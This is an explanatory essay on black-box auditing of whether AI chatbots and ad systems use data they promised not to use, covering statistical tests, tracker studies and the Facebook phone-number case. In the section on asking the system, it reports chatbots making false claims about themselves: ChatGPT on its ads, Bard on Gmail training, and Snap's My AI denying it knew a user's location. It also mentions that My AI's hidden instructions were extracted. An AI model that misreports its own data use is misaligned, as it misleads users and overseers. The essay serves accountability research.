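# Testing from outside whether AI systems use data they promised not to use

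## What is being promised, and what can an outsider observe?

Companies that run AI systems hold a great deal of private data, and many promise not to use some of it for certain purposes. On 21 November 2025, for example, Google posted on the social network X: "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model." Google was responding to what it called misleading reports, according to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. One such report was *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025), published the day before by the security company Malwarebytes. It told readers to switch off two Gmail settings and warned that AI training might otherwise continue. Malwarebytes corrected the article on 22 November, after looking more closely at Google's documentation and other reporting. Both the accusation and the correction were based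 on reading Google's wording, not on testing Gemini.

A similar dispute over LinkedIn ended differently, though again without an outside test. In January 2025 a customer, Alessandro De La Torre, sued the company, alleging that it had shared private messages with third parties involved in AI despite promising to use customer data only to improve its own services. De La Torre dropped the suit nine days later, according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025). According to ITPro's *LinkedIn lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn*, De La Torre's lawyer explained that LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it did not use the messages. Few users will get such evidence from a company. The question here is what an auditor, meaning anyone who checks such a promise, can establish with little more than a user account.

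### Five kinds of promise and the traces of breaking them

Some promises forbid a system to read certain content at all. Gemini can search a user's Gmail and Google Photos to answer questions, but Google says it keeps that connection off until the user turns it on (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). To find out whether anything has opened a document, an auditor can put a link in it that exists nowhere else and wait for a visit. *Honey Sheets* (2016), a study of what criminals do with leaked spreadsheets, used such links. Each click sent a request to the researchers' server, which recorded the visitor's internet address and the time. A visit is strong evidence that someone or something had the document, but the absence of visits is much weaker evidence that nothing did, because software can read a page without following its links.

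Other promises allow the company to read the data but forbid it to share them with third parties. OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* not to share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. An auditor can test such a promise by watching network traffic, the requests that a browser sends while a person uses a website. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) did this for 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, in *Penny for Your Prompts*. They asked most of the general-purpose chatbots about the weather in a city and then about a dentist, and asked those on health, legal and education sites questions suited to the subject. They searched the outgoing requests for the question and the title that the website had given the conversation. On 21 sites, the title went to a tracker (a company that collects data on web visitors for advertising or analytics), and on nine sites, the user's exact words did.

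Trackers received conversation content because their scripts routinely copy the title of whatever page a visitor has open. On a shop's website that title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot website often puts a summary of the user's question there. Several of the companies state in their privacy notices that they do not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, but Bekos and colleagues found advertising and analytics scripts collecting conversation content on their sites. The researchers could see from the traffic that the content arrived, but not what the recipients did with it. Because they accepted every consent prompt, they also could not tell whether any site ignored a refusal.

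*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of 20 chatbots, using a single sensitive prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen sent some information to at least one third party, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. The privacy policies for those three name some recipients of data but not Clarity. In the private chat modes that some chatbots offer, no conversation content or user identity reached any third party.

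However, browser traffic doesn't show what a company's servers do with data after receiving it. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT's website send data with fields belonging to two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address at chatgpt.com, but what happened to the data after that wasn't visible from the browser. A marker that travels with the data can reveal some of what happens next. In *CanaryTrap* (2020), researchers gave third-party Facebook apps unique email addresses, so unexpected mail to one of them pointed to the app that had been given that address.

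A promise about advertising can be narrower still. The company may hold the data and use it to run the service, but may not let it influence which ads a person sees. The trace of a broken promise is a difference between the ads shown to two accounts that differ only in the forbidden data. Similarly, a user who has switched off a chatbot's memory expects a new conversation not to draw on earlier ones, so the trace is an answer that changes with what the user said in an earlier conversation.

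Training leaves the faintest trace. It adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, so that the model predicts text better. The model may then assign a slightly higher probability to a text it was trained on than it otherwise would have, and the auditor looks for that shift. The wording of the promise also matters. Woodward writes that Gemini does not train "directly" on a user's inbox or photo library, but that Google does train on prompts and on Gemini's responses, after steps to filter or obfuscate personal data. If Gemini finds a license plate number in a connected photo and repeats it to the owner, it has done what Google said it would do. If a detail from an email turned up in a later model, the auditor would still have to ask whether it came from the inbox or from a response that had mentioned it.

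Promises also have exceptions that an auditor can trigger by accident. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed the policies of the main chatbot companies as of September 2025. OpenAI's terms then allowed it to train on an entire conversation if the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, even if the user had opted out of training. If an auditor had clicked either button and later found signs of training on that conversation, this would not have shown that OpenAI broke its promise.

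### When data counts as used

"Use" needs a stricter meaning than it has in ordinary speech. A system uses a forbidden input if changing that input, with all else held fixed, changes what the system does. The definition follows Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, who studied how outsiders can detect what websites do with visitors' data. Write *h* for the forbidden input, *l* for all the other inputs, and *Q*(*h*, *l*) for the probabilities of the various outputs that the system might produce. The system makes no use of the forbidden input if

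*Q*(*h*₁, *l*) = *Q*(*h*₂, *l*)

for every choice of *h*₁, *h*₂ and *l*. If the two sides differ for even one choice, there is use. The definition compares probabilities, and not single outputs, because advertising systems and chatbots can respond differently to the same input by chance. Computer scientists call the condition noninterference, and Tschantz and colleagues prove that it fails exactly when the forbidden input has a causal effect on the output. This lets an auditor borrow the methods that scientists use to find out whether a drug has an effect.

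Under this definition, an outsider cannot always tell who used the data. Suppose Google passes a fact about a visitor to an advertiser, the advertiser raises its bid, and Google then shows a different ad. The fact has affected Google and its advertisers taken together, rather than Google alone. Tschantz and colleagues accept this limit because an outsider cannot hold the advertisers' behavior fixed.

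A company can collect, store or share data without using it. During its lawsuit with the New York Times, OpenAI came under a court order to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have removed within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order's obligations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company still stores some user data from April to September of that year. By OpenAI's account, only a small legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. If that is right, deleting the stored chats would not change ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT does not use them in the sense defined here, and a test that reported no use would be correct. A person who deleted a chat may still strongly object to OpenAI keeping a copy, but questioning ChatGPT would not reveal that the copy exists.

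### What an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot see the code, weights, logs or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to how most people use Google Search or ChatGPT. Black-box access also includes observing network traffic, since the requests leave through the auditor's own browser.

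In practice, an outsider has less control over a system than a software tester, who can restart a program and run it twice from the same state. Nobody outside Google can reset its advertising system, as Tschantz and colleagues point out, and advertisers and other users supply inputs that the auditor neither controls nor sees.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Some services report the logarithm of that probability, called the log probability, along with the text. Suppose that training on a private letter raised the probability of one word in it from 0.90 to 0.95. An observer who sees only the text would need several hundred repeated queries to tell the two values apart, because the same word would appear nearly every time in either case. A single query that returns log probabilities would show −0.05 instead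 of −0.11. The observer would still have to work out what the value would have been without the training, which is harder.

Cen and Alur count log probabilities as grey-box access, as do Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In that paper, white-box access means full access to the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code and the training data. An auditor with the complete training data could search it for the letter.

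### How often a test is wrong

Tschantz and colleagues give a short proof that no black-box test can establish with certainty whether a system uses particular data. If a test reports use after examining a system's outputs, a second system could produce exactly the same outputs regardless of its inputs, and the test would wrongly report use there too. A similar argument rules out certainty that a system does not use the data. An auditor can still keep errors rare and state how rare they are.

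The usual method is to assume that the system did not use the data (the null hypothesis) and to reject that assumption only if it would make the observations very unlikely. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. To see what can go wrong, suppose we test 100 innocent systems, which do not use the forbidden data, and 100 guilty ones, which do.

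| | Test reports use | Test reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innocent systems | 5 | 95 |
| 100 guilty systems | 60 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent systems for which the test reports use, here 5%. The power, or true positive rate, is the share of guilty systems that the test detects, here 60%. With power this low, a negative result is weak evidence of innocence, since 40 guilty systems in the table also produce one. How far to trust a positive result depends on how common guilty systems are, which the table doesn't measure. In the table, 60 of the 65 positive results are correct. With 1,000 innocent systems and only 10 guilty ones, the same test would flag about 50 innocent systems and 6 guilty ones, so most positive results would be wrong.

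Many tests produce a score, and the auditor reports that a system uses the forbidden data when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more systems that use the data but also wrongly flags more that don't. Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen system that uses the data scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

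The test in the table has only two possible scores and an AUROC of 0.775. A test that reported use for all 100 systems that used the data, and for 45 of the 100 that did not, would have the same AUROC but would be useless for accusing anybody. The false positive rate is therefore the first number to ask for when someone claims that a particular company broke its word.

### Why asking the system does not help

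Asking the chatbot what data it uses would be much easier than testing it, but the answer may be wrong. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* describes an example from February 2026, just after OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT. A reporter asked ChatGPT why none had appeared. ChatGPT replied, with a chart, that ads ran only on mobile devices and that the reporter was using a web browser. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication that this was entirely untrue. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT by default cannot see the ads shown to a user, so the explanation could not have come from observing them.

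A chatbot's answers can also list training data that its maker denies using. In March 2023 the AI researcher Kate Crawford asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, where its dataset came from. The answer included Google's internal data, some of it from Gmail. Crawford posted the answer, assuming it was wrong, and Google replied that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data", as Information Age reported in *Google denies training its AI with your emails* (2023).

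The programmer Simon Willison explained how such an answer arises in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (2023). A language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next, and "Gmail" is a likely word after "Google's internal data". A model's training data also exists before the model does, so it contains no description of the finished model. A company can fill this gap by giving the chatbot instructions or search results. The chatbot can then repeat what the company has written about itself, but this adds no evidence beyond the company's own word.

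Google's denial was not a test either. Willison found it convincing partly because Google had published the makeup of the training data for LaMDA, the model behind Bard, and partly because training on private mail would have been reckless. Those are decent reasons, but they concern what Google would plausibly do. Crawford complained that researchers "have no way to know" what such models are trained on.

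The opposite error turned up a month later in My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*, describe a widely shared exchange in which My AI denied knowing where a user was and then gave the location of the nearest McDonald's. David An, a student and software developer, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included the user's city and an order not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. Snap said My AI had the location only if the user had already given Snapchat permission, and Snap (2023) later announced changes to make clear when the chatbot had it. So Snap may well not have broken any promise about the data itself. My AI's denial was still worthless as evidence of whether it had the location. The restaurant answer was good evidence that it did,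 because My AI could hardly have produced that answer without the user's location.

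## How does a controlled experiment show that an input was used?

An auditor can borrow the method of drug trials, which compare groups. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a scientist testing a drug on mice. The scientist can give a mouse the drug or withhold it, but cannot see what would have happened to the same mouse in the other case. So the scientist gives the drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group of mice and compares the two halves. If every treated mouse dies and every untreated mouse lives, the drug could still be harmless, but only if chance had put all the mice that were going to die anyway into the treated half.

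An auditor of an advertising system uses sock-puppet accounts as experimental subjects. The auditor runs these accounts, which pose as ordinary users. The interests or traits an account displays are its persona. The auditor gives the forbidden data to the treatment accounts but not to the control accounts, which are otherwise identical.

### From twenty accounts to a p-value

Suppose a social network promises that private messages will not influence its ads. An auditor opens 20 accounts with the same settings and no history, and randomly picks ten for treatment. Those ten exchange private messages about getting a dog. The ten control accounts exchange just as many messages, at the same times, about topics of no use to advertisers. If the control accounts sent no messages, a difference in ads might come from the treatment group's extra activity rather than from what its messages said. Tschantz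 and colleagues similarly warn that a scientist who handles only the treated mice cannot tell the effect of the drug from the effect of the handling.

The auditor then has all 20 accounts load the same pages during the same hours, because ads change over time, and records the ads each account sees. The auditor has already decided to measure whether an account sees at least one ad for dog products. An auditor who chose the outcome after looking through the ads could nearly always find some kind of ad that one group had seen more often.

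If six of the ten treatment accounts see a dog ad and one of the ten control accounts does, a permutation test measures how easily chance could have produced this difference. If the messages had no influence, each account would have seen the same ads in either group. In that case, seven accounts were going to see a dog ad anyway, and random assignment happened to put six of them in the treatment group. There are 184,756 equally likely ways to pick ten accounts out of 20, and in 5,291 of them the treatment group contains at least six of the seven. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 5,291/184,756, or about 0.029. It is one-sided because it counts only differences in the expected direction, with more dog ads in the treatment group.

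| Accounts that saw a dog ad | Equally or more lopsided ways to draw the groups | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 treatment, 1 of 10 control | 5,291 of 184,756 | 0.029 |
| 9 of 10 treatment, 1 of 10 control | 101 of 184,756 | 0.0005 |

Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so either result would count as evidence of use if the experiment tested only dog ads. The probability that the company did not use the data also depends on how common such use is among AI systems, so a p-value of 0.029 does not mean that this probability is 2.9%.

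The same recipe works for any outcome that the auditor can turn into a number. Write *s* for the difference between the groups on that number. Then

*p* = (number of ways to draw the groups that give a difference of at least *s*) / (number of all ways to draw them)

The test doesn't require a theory of how the company picks ads. When Tschantz and colleagues reloaded a newspaper's page 200 times in each of two browsers, each browser seemed to get certain kinds of ads for a while and then switch to others. A test that relied on a standard model of how ads vary would probably have used the wrong model.

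The choice of outcome affects how much the test can detect. In another experiment, Tschantz and colleagues ran ten browsers at a time, had five of them visit websites about cars, and then collected up to 50 text ads from each browser. They did this 20 times. The permutation test found an effect in 18 of the 20 runs when they compared the number of car-related ads per browser, but in none when they recorded only whether a browser had received any. They recommend choosing the outcome with a small pilot study, then collecting fresh data for the test.

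An experiment also needs enough accounts. Guha and colleagues studied Google's ads using three browsers. Two had the same persona, to show how much ads vary even when the persona is the same, and the third had a different one. This baseline was a good idea, but Tschantz and colleagues, who later re-examined the study, calculated that a permutation test on three browsers can never give a p-value below about 0.17, however different the ads are.

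### Testing fifty themes at once

An auditor rarely knows which ads a private message would trigger, so they might sort the ads into 50 themes, such as pets, travel and loans, and test each one. At a threshold of 0.05, a company that ignored the messages entirely could still produce two or three "significant" themes on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The chance of even one false alarm among the 50 is then at most 5%. The result of six against one, with its p-value of 0.029, no longer meets the threshold, but nine against one still does.

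This correction can increase the number of accounts needed, so the auditor should calculate that number before opening any. With five accounts in each group, there are only 252 ways to assign the accounts to groups, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.004 and no result could pass a threshold of 0.001. Passing that threshold requires at least seven accounts per group, and with seven, only a perfect split would pass.

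An auditor who tests many inputs as well as many ads has to make even more comparisons. Columbia University's *Sunlight*, a tool for finding out which emails or searches trigger which ads, gives its accounts overlapping but not identical sets of emails and compares the ads they receive. This method needs fewer accounts because each one helps test several emails, but every pairing of an email with an ad is another chance for a false alarm.

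A different remedy is to search for differences in one part of the data and test them in another. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built this into AdFisher, a tool that runs experiments on Google's ads with simulated users. In one experiment, they set the gender on Google's ad settings page to female for half of 1,000 users and male for the rest, and had all of them visit job websites. Their hardware could run only ten users at a time, so they ran 100 blocks of ten and assigned the genders at random within each block. The permutation test also reshuffled labels only within blocks, so it never compared users from different days.

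The researchers trained a machine-learning program on the ads from 900 of these users to predict which gender a user had been given. It predicted correctly for 93% of the remaining 100, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The program could search through any number of patterns in the first 900 without raising the false positive rate, because the researchers tested only its accuracy on the last 100. They also used the Holm-Bonferroni method to correct for having run five gender experiments. This method applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and progressively looser ones to the rest, in order, until one fails. The corrected p-value was below 0.00005.

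The ads that best identified the male accounts were for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to male accounts and 318 times to female ones. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, the program's accuracy was 55%, which was not significant. This time Google showed the coaching ads only 48 times, all to male accounts. The first result was still sound, but it described Google's ads in May 2014. A company that fails such a test one month may pass it the next because an advertiser has ended a campaign.

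### Other sources of false alarms

Identical accounts can get different results for the same search. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons: the search company updates its index, its data centers hold slightly different copies, and it runs trials that alter results for some visitors. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", Google included results about the shop in Hawaii.

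To account for chance variation, testers can first compare identical accounts, then count a difference as evidence only if it exceeds the differences among them. Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, including profile information, search history and type of browser. On Google and Bing, only being logged in and the user's IP address changed the results by more than the variation among identical accounts.

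If all the treatment accounts connect from one internet address and all the control accounts from another, the auditor may mistake a difference in location for use of the private messages. Cookies (small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor) can also mislead the auditor by carrying one account's history over to the next. Datta and colleagues started every simulated user in a fresh browser and ran them all from one machine, so both groups had the same address. But a company may notice that many users share an address and show them all the same ads, and the test would then miss real use.

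Auditors can instead spread their accounts over many IP addresses, and also assign the addresses at random. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed its accounts through a service with 100 residential IP addresses in the United States, and checked that the browsers did not leak their real location.

Accounts can also affect one another, since they draw on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets. Tschantz and colleagues compared browsers that ran alone with browsers that ran beside seven others. In four repetitions, the browsers running alone saw 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads, and those running with others saw 25, 33, 47 and 52. Many standard statistical tests assume that accounts don't affect one another. The permutation test does not need that assumption, because if the system does not use the forbidden data, redrawing the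 groups would change nothing, however much the accounts interfere with each other. Interference does make the size of an effect harder to interpret. For instance, if treatment accounts use up an advertiser's budget, the control accounts may see fewer of its ads than they otherwise would.

If an auditor randomly assigns ten browsers and collects 50 ads from each, the data contain 500 ads but only ten independent assignments. Treating the ads as 500 independent observations is a tempting mistake because it makes the test seem very powerful. Ads shown to the same browser are often related. For example, a browser that happens to land in a pool of car ads may see 20 of them as a result of that one accident.

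Tschantz and colleagues tested how often different statistical methods give false alarms by repeating their car experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, so that any significant result was a false alarm. In 20 runs, the permutation tests, which compared browsers, each gave one false alarm, about what a 5% threshold should produce. A chi-squared test, a common method that here counted each ad separately, gave 12. In one run of the original experiment, the chi-squared test gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, while the permutation test on the number of car ads per browser gave 0.087, which is not significant. An auditor can collect as many ads per account as time allows, but should reduce them to one number per account before testing, or use a method that allows for the clumping of ads.

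### When permitted information gives the same result

If the auditor skipped the lots and compared the ads that real men and women see, a difference would not show that the company used gender. Men and women also differ in what they read, buy and click on, and the company may be free to use all of that. A permitted correlate is information that the system is allowed to use and that is correlated with the forbidden data.

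A change to Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool shows how closely permitted data can track prohibited data. The tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. In a 2019 settlement over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed that for housing, credit and job ads the tool would no longer consider certain profile fields, including age, gender, religious views, political views and zip code. Facebook called the modified tool Special Ad Audiences and said it relied on similarities in online behavior.

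Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested both tools with lists of 10,000 people drawn from public voter records. They ran the same plain ad for Google Search with each resulting audience and used Facebook's statistics to check who saw it. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool were women. For the new tool, which did not receive gender as an input, the figure was 91.2%. When the list contained only people aged 18 to 24, the people who saw the ad had an average age of about 22 with both tools.

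Facebook does not report the race of people in an audience, so the researchers estimated it from the overlap between each audience and large lists of North Carolina voters. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained about 62% of the people on the large list of Black voters and 12% of those on the list of white voters. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were on neither list.

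Sapiezynski and colleagues say they do not believe Facebook broke the settlement. The skew would be expected if people's online behavior correlates with their gender, age and race. It may still be discriminatory, and the researchers argue that removing fields from a system's inputs is a poor way to prevent discrimination. But an auditor who took the skew as proof that Facebook had used the gender field would have accused it falsely. To test whether the tool used that field, someone would have to change it on randomly chosen accounts, leave the accounts' behavior unchanged, and see whether the tool then selected different accounts.

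### What random assignment can settle

Random assignment works best for data that the auditor can create. An auditor can write emails, speak to an Amazon Echo or talk with a chatbot, and can randomly choose which accounts do so. The treatment and control accounts then differ only by chance in the permitted data that correlate with the input being tested, and the p-value accounts for chance differences. A statistically significant difference between the two groups' outputs is therefore good evidence that the treatment caused it.

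The auditor should also make sure that the treatment contains only the forbidden data. Datta and colleagues sent half of their simulated users to the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse. Those users later saw ads for a rehabilitation center called Watershed 3,309 times, and the control group never did. However, Watershed's own website was among the 100, so the center may have been advertising to people who had visited its site, a common practice called remarketing. The experiment showed that the visits changed the ads, but not that Google had classed these users as interested in substance abuse. In the dog-message example, no account should click on a link to a pet shop, because the shop could then cause the ads in a way that the promise does not cover.

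An auditor can't randomly assign gender, race or illness, but can vary a signal of them, such as a profile setting or a first name. The result then applies only to that signal. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, found no significant difference in the number of ads between accounts with male and female names. The researchers point out that TikTok may not infer gender from names but could still infer it from something else.

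Some promises are also broader than any single input. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes several versions of a shop that markets baby products. One version takes customers' pregnancy status from its pharmacy's records, which an experiment could reveal by changing those records. Another version infers who is pregnant from their purchases. Changing the pharmacy records would then have no effect, although a promise not to use health information might well forbid the inference. The shop could also hide the pattern by sending the ads to customers who are not pregnant and are unlikely to look at them. From outside, the ads would no longer be correlated with pregnancy, just as if the shop had chosen customers by some unrelated purchase. The researchers examine the program's code to tell these two cases apart. Because an experiment can more easily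 show whether a shop used a particular record than whether it used "health information", an auditor should first establish which of the two the company promised not to use.

### Separating attributes from behavior with AI-driven accounts

Social media feeds are harder to test than ads on a news page, because what a user sees depends on what the user did earlier. Auditors have usually written fixed scripts for their accounts. An account posing as an older conservative then differs from one posing as a young progressive in both its birth date and the posts it clicks on. If their feeds differ, the auditor cannot tell whether the platform responded to the birth date or to the clicks.

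Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two by letting a language model, GPT-4o, decide what each account did. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all, on the social network X in November 2024. For every post, the model received the persona's description, which was the same for all 80 accounts, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Within each persona, the researchers randomly assigned 20 accounts to a baseline profile, 20 to a different birth date, 20 to a display name suggesting a different gender, and 20 to an internet address in a different place.

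This comparison works even if the model imitates a person imperfectly. If GPT-4o likes too many posts, it should do so in all four groups. The accounts will not all take the same actions, since they may see different posts, but that difference results from how X responded to the profile. An auditor could test a promise about birth dates in the same way, by changing the date and keeping the persona the same.

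Morosini and colleagues measured how much more political, toxic or otherwise notable content each account saw in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. Averaged over all personas, the three signals had little effect. Two of 18 comparisons were significant at 5%, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the researchers allowed the effects to differ between personas, they could reject the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona for all six types of content, and these results remained significant after correction. The same profile change seemed to raise some personas' exposure to a type of content and lower others', so the effects canceled out in the average.

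The analysis allowed for correlation between observations from the same account, but it relied on a regression model. Because the researchers had assigned the profiles at random, a permutation test within each persona would have been a useful check. They also cannot say with confidence which personas X treated differently, because 26 of the 252 effects were significant at the 5% level and chance alone would produce about 13. Each group had only 20 accounts, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory.

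## Have advertising systems been caught using data they were not supposed to use?

Auditors have caught several advertising systems using data that people had good reason to think was off limits. They have less often shown that a company broke a promise, because most of the companies never clearly said they would not use the data. The best evidence concerns phone numbers that people gave Facebook to protect their accounts.

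### Phone numbers given to Facebook for security

Two-factor authentication makes an account harder to steal by requiring a code as well as a password. Many Facebook users receive the code by text message, so they give Facebook a phone number. In early 2018, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, tested whether advertisers could then use that number to reach them. (PII is personally identifying information, such as a phone number or an email address.)

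Facebook had not promised to keep phone numbers added for security out of ad targeting. Its data policy said that it used "the information we have about you" to personalize ads, which covers almost anything. But people adding a security number on the website were told only that it would help them reset a password, find friends, get text updates "and more". The words "and more" linked to the policy. In the mobile app, Facebook did not mention other uses.

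The researchers found their evidence in a tool that lets advertisers upload a list of phone numbers. Facebook matches the numbers to its users and estimates how many active users an ad could reach. An auditor could in principle add one number to a list and see whether the estimate rises. To prevent this, Facebook blurred the estimates. The researchers worked out that it rounded the true count to an even number, shifted it by a random amount drawn from 20 possible values, and rounded the result to the nearest ten. The random amount depended on the exact contents of the list, so uploading the same list twice gave the same estimate, but adding a fake number led Facebook to draw a new random amount.

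They therefore made 50 extra lists, each holding one impossible phone number, and combined their main list with every possible pair of these. That gave 1,225 estimates of the same audience, each with its own random shift. They also chose a main list for which one more active user would raise the rounded count by two. That increase should make the lowest reported estimate appear in about 123 fewer of the 1,225 readings, or 10% of the total. The researchers counted any drop of more than 90 as a match. In earlier trials without a change in the count, the figure had never moved by more than 60. The method matched all five of the researchers' own phone numbers and email addresses, and none of the invented ones they tried.

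The researchers bought new SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a Facebook user. They gave Facebook each remaining number in only one way and checked for a month whether advertisers could target it. If so, they ran an ad aimed at that number and checked whether the ad appeared in the account that should have received it.

| How Facebook got the contact detail | When advertisers could target it | Did the test ad arrive? |
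|---|---|---|
| User's profile | Within 6 days | No |
| Messenger app | After 9 days | No |
| Alerts about unrecognized logins | After 17 days | Yes |
| Two-factor authentication | After 22 days | Yes |
| Another person's uploaded contacts | Within 36 days | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Not within a month | Not applicable |
| A list uploaded by an advertiser | Not within a month | Not applicable |

This experiment had no control group and tested only one or two contact details per route. A number that matched nobody began to match somebody after the researchers gave it to Facebook, and an ad addressed to that number then appeared in the right account. Coincidence is unlikely to explain both results, so these few tests were enough, though a study of which ads people happen to see would need far more. The negative results are weaker because the researchers tried WhatsApp in only one configuration, and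 they point out that Facebook might use WhatsApp numbers in other circumstances.

Checking only for the ads would have been a poor test. No ad arrived for two of the five routes that Facebook used, although the researchers bid four times the default price. Even in the successful campaigns, they received fewer than half of the different ads they had aimed at each number.

The number from another person's contacts is perhaps the most troubling case. The account holder had never given it to Facebook, and it did not appear in the copy of their data that Facebook let them download, so someone who relied on that download to check how Facebook used their data would have missed it.

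In September 2018 Facebook admitted that it might use phone numbers given for security to target advertising (Fleishman, *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads*, 2018). It defended the practice as part of offering people a better experience (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook admits phone numbers may be used to target ads*, 2018). The digital rights group EFF wrote that the practice contradicted earlier statements by Facebook's representatives. If so, the researchers had found something closer to a broken promise than the written policy suggests.

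In July 2019 the US Department of Justice (2019) filed a complaint against Facebook on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaint alleged that Facebook had told people their phone numbers were for security and, in some cases, for finding friends, and that it had deceived them by not adequately disclosing that it also used the numbers for advertising. The FTC (2019) announced that Facebook had agreed to settle, pay $5 billion, and stop using phone numbers for advertising if they were obtained for security features.

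The complaint sought a civil penalty, which came to $5 billion, for five of its six counts. Those five alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. The sixth count, which covered the phone numbers, fell under the general ban on deceptive business practices and was not part of the penalty claim. Because the company settled, no court decided whether its silence had been deceptive.

A federal court entered the order in April 2020, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*. The FTC has since sought to revise the settlement. In January 2024, a judge refused to stop it from doing so while Facebook's parent company, Meta, pursued an appeal, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* (2019). The order gave auditors an explicit rule to test, but by then they could no longer use the tool Venkatadri and colleagues had used, Facebook's reach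 estimates for uploaded lists. Facebook had removed these estimates in 2018, after the researchers showed that they could leak information about users. It still provided the number of matched users at the time, which auditors might have used instead.

### Sensitive emails and Google's ads

Google made a clearer statement about Gmail, saying that it did not target ads on sensitive topics, although at the time it chose some ads based on the contents of people's emails and told them so. In *XRay* (2014), Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues gave accounts overlapping sets of emails to test which email had led to which ad. If an ad appears in many accounts that hold a certain email and never in accounts without it, that email probably triggered the ad.

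One of the test emails contained the words "depression", "depressed" and "sad". Others concerned subjects such as pregnancy, race, sexual orientation, divorce and loans. A project page from Columbia University lists ads that correlated strongly with such emails. XRay identified 80–90% of the associations between data and outputs, and a similar share of the associations it reported were correct. However, it could not estimate how likely any particular association was to be wrong, and an accusation against Google would require that estimate.

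On one day of a 33-day experiment with Sunlight, a later tool from the same group at Columbia University, the researchers had 119 Gmail accounts, 327 emails and 4,099 different ads, or about 1.3 million possible pairings of an email with an ad. Testing every pairing at a 5% threshold could produce about 67,000 false alarms. Sunlight instead split its accounts into a search group and a test group, as AdFisher did, and corrected for the number of tests.

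This caution made Sunlight miss many true associations. The researchers could measure how many on Amazon and YouTube, because both sites tell users why they recommend an item. Every association Sunlight reported was correct, but it found only 46% of the true ones on Amazon and 52% on YouTube. Rare ads are especially hard to link to an email. Suppose each email is in a fifth of the accounts, and an ad appears in only three of the accounts used for testing. Even if all three contain the same email, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.2³, or 0.008, which is too high to be significant after the correction in a large experiment.

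Gmail did not explain its ads in such detail, so the researchers judged by eye whether the associations made sense, and about 95% did. One that they counted as an error involved a luggage company's ad, which Gmail had shown 437 times, almost always beside an email about ordering cheap drugs online. They couldn't explain the connection, but because the ad had appeared so often, they thought it was probably targeted in some way. So an auditor who dismisses every association that seems odd will sometimes miss real use of the data.

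The researchers concluded that their results contradicted two statements by Google about sensitive and prohibited topics. Of the older audits, this one comes closest to showing that a company did something it had denied doing. But the experiment could not show whether an advertiser had chosen a sensitive keyword or Google's software had made the match on its own.

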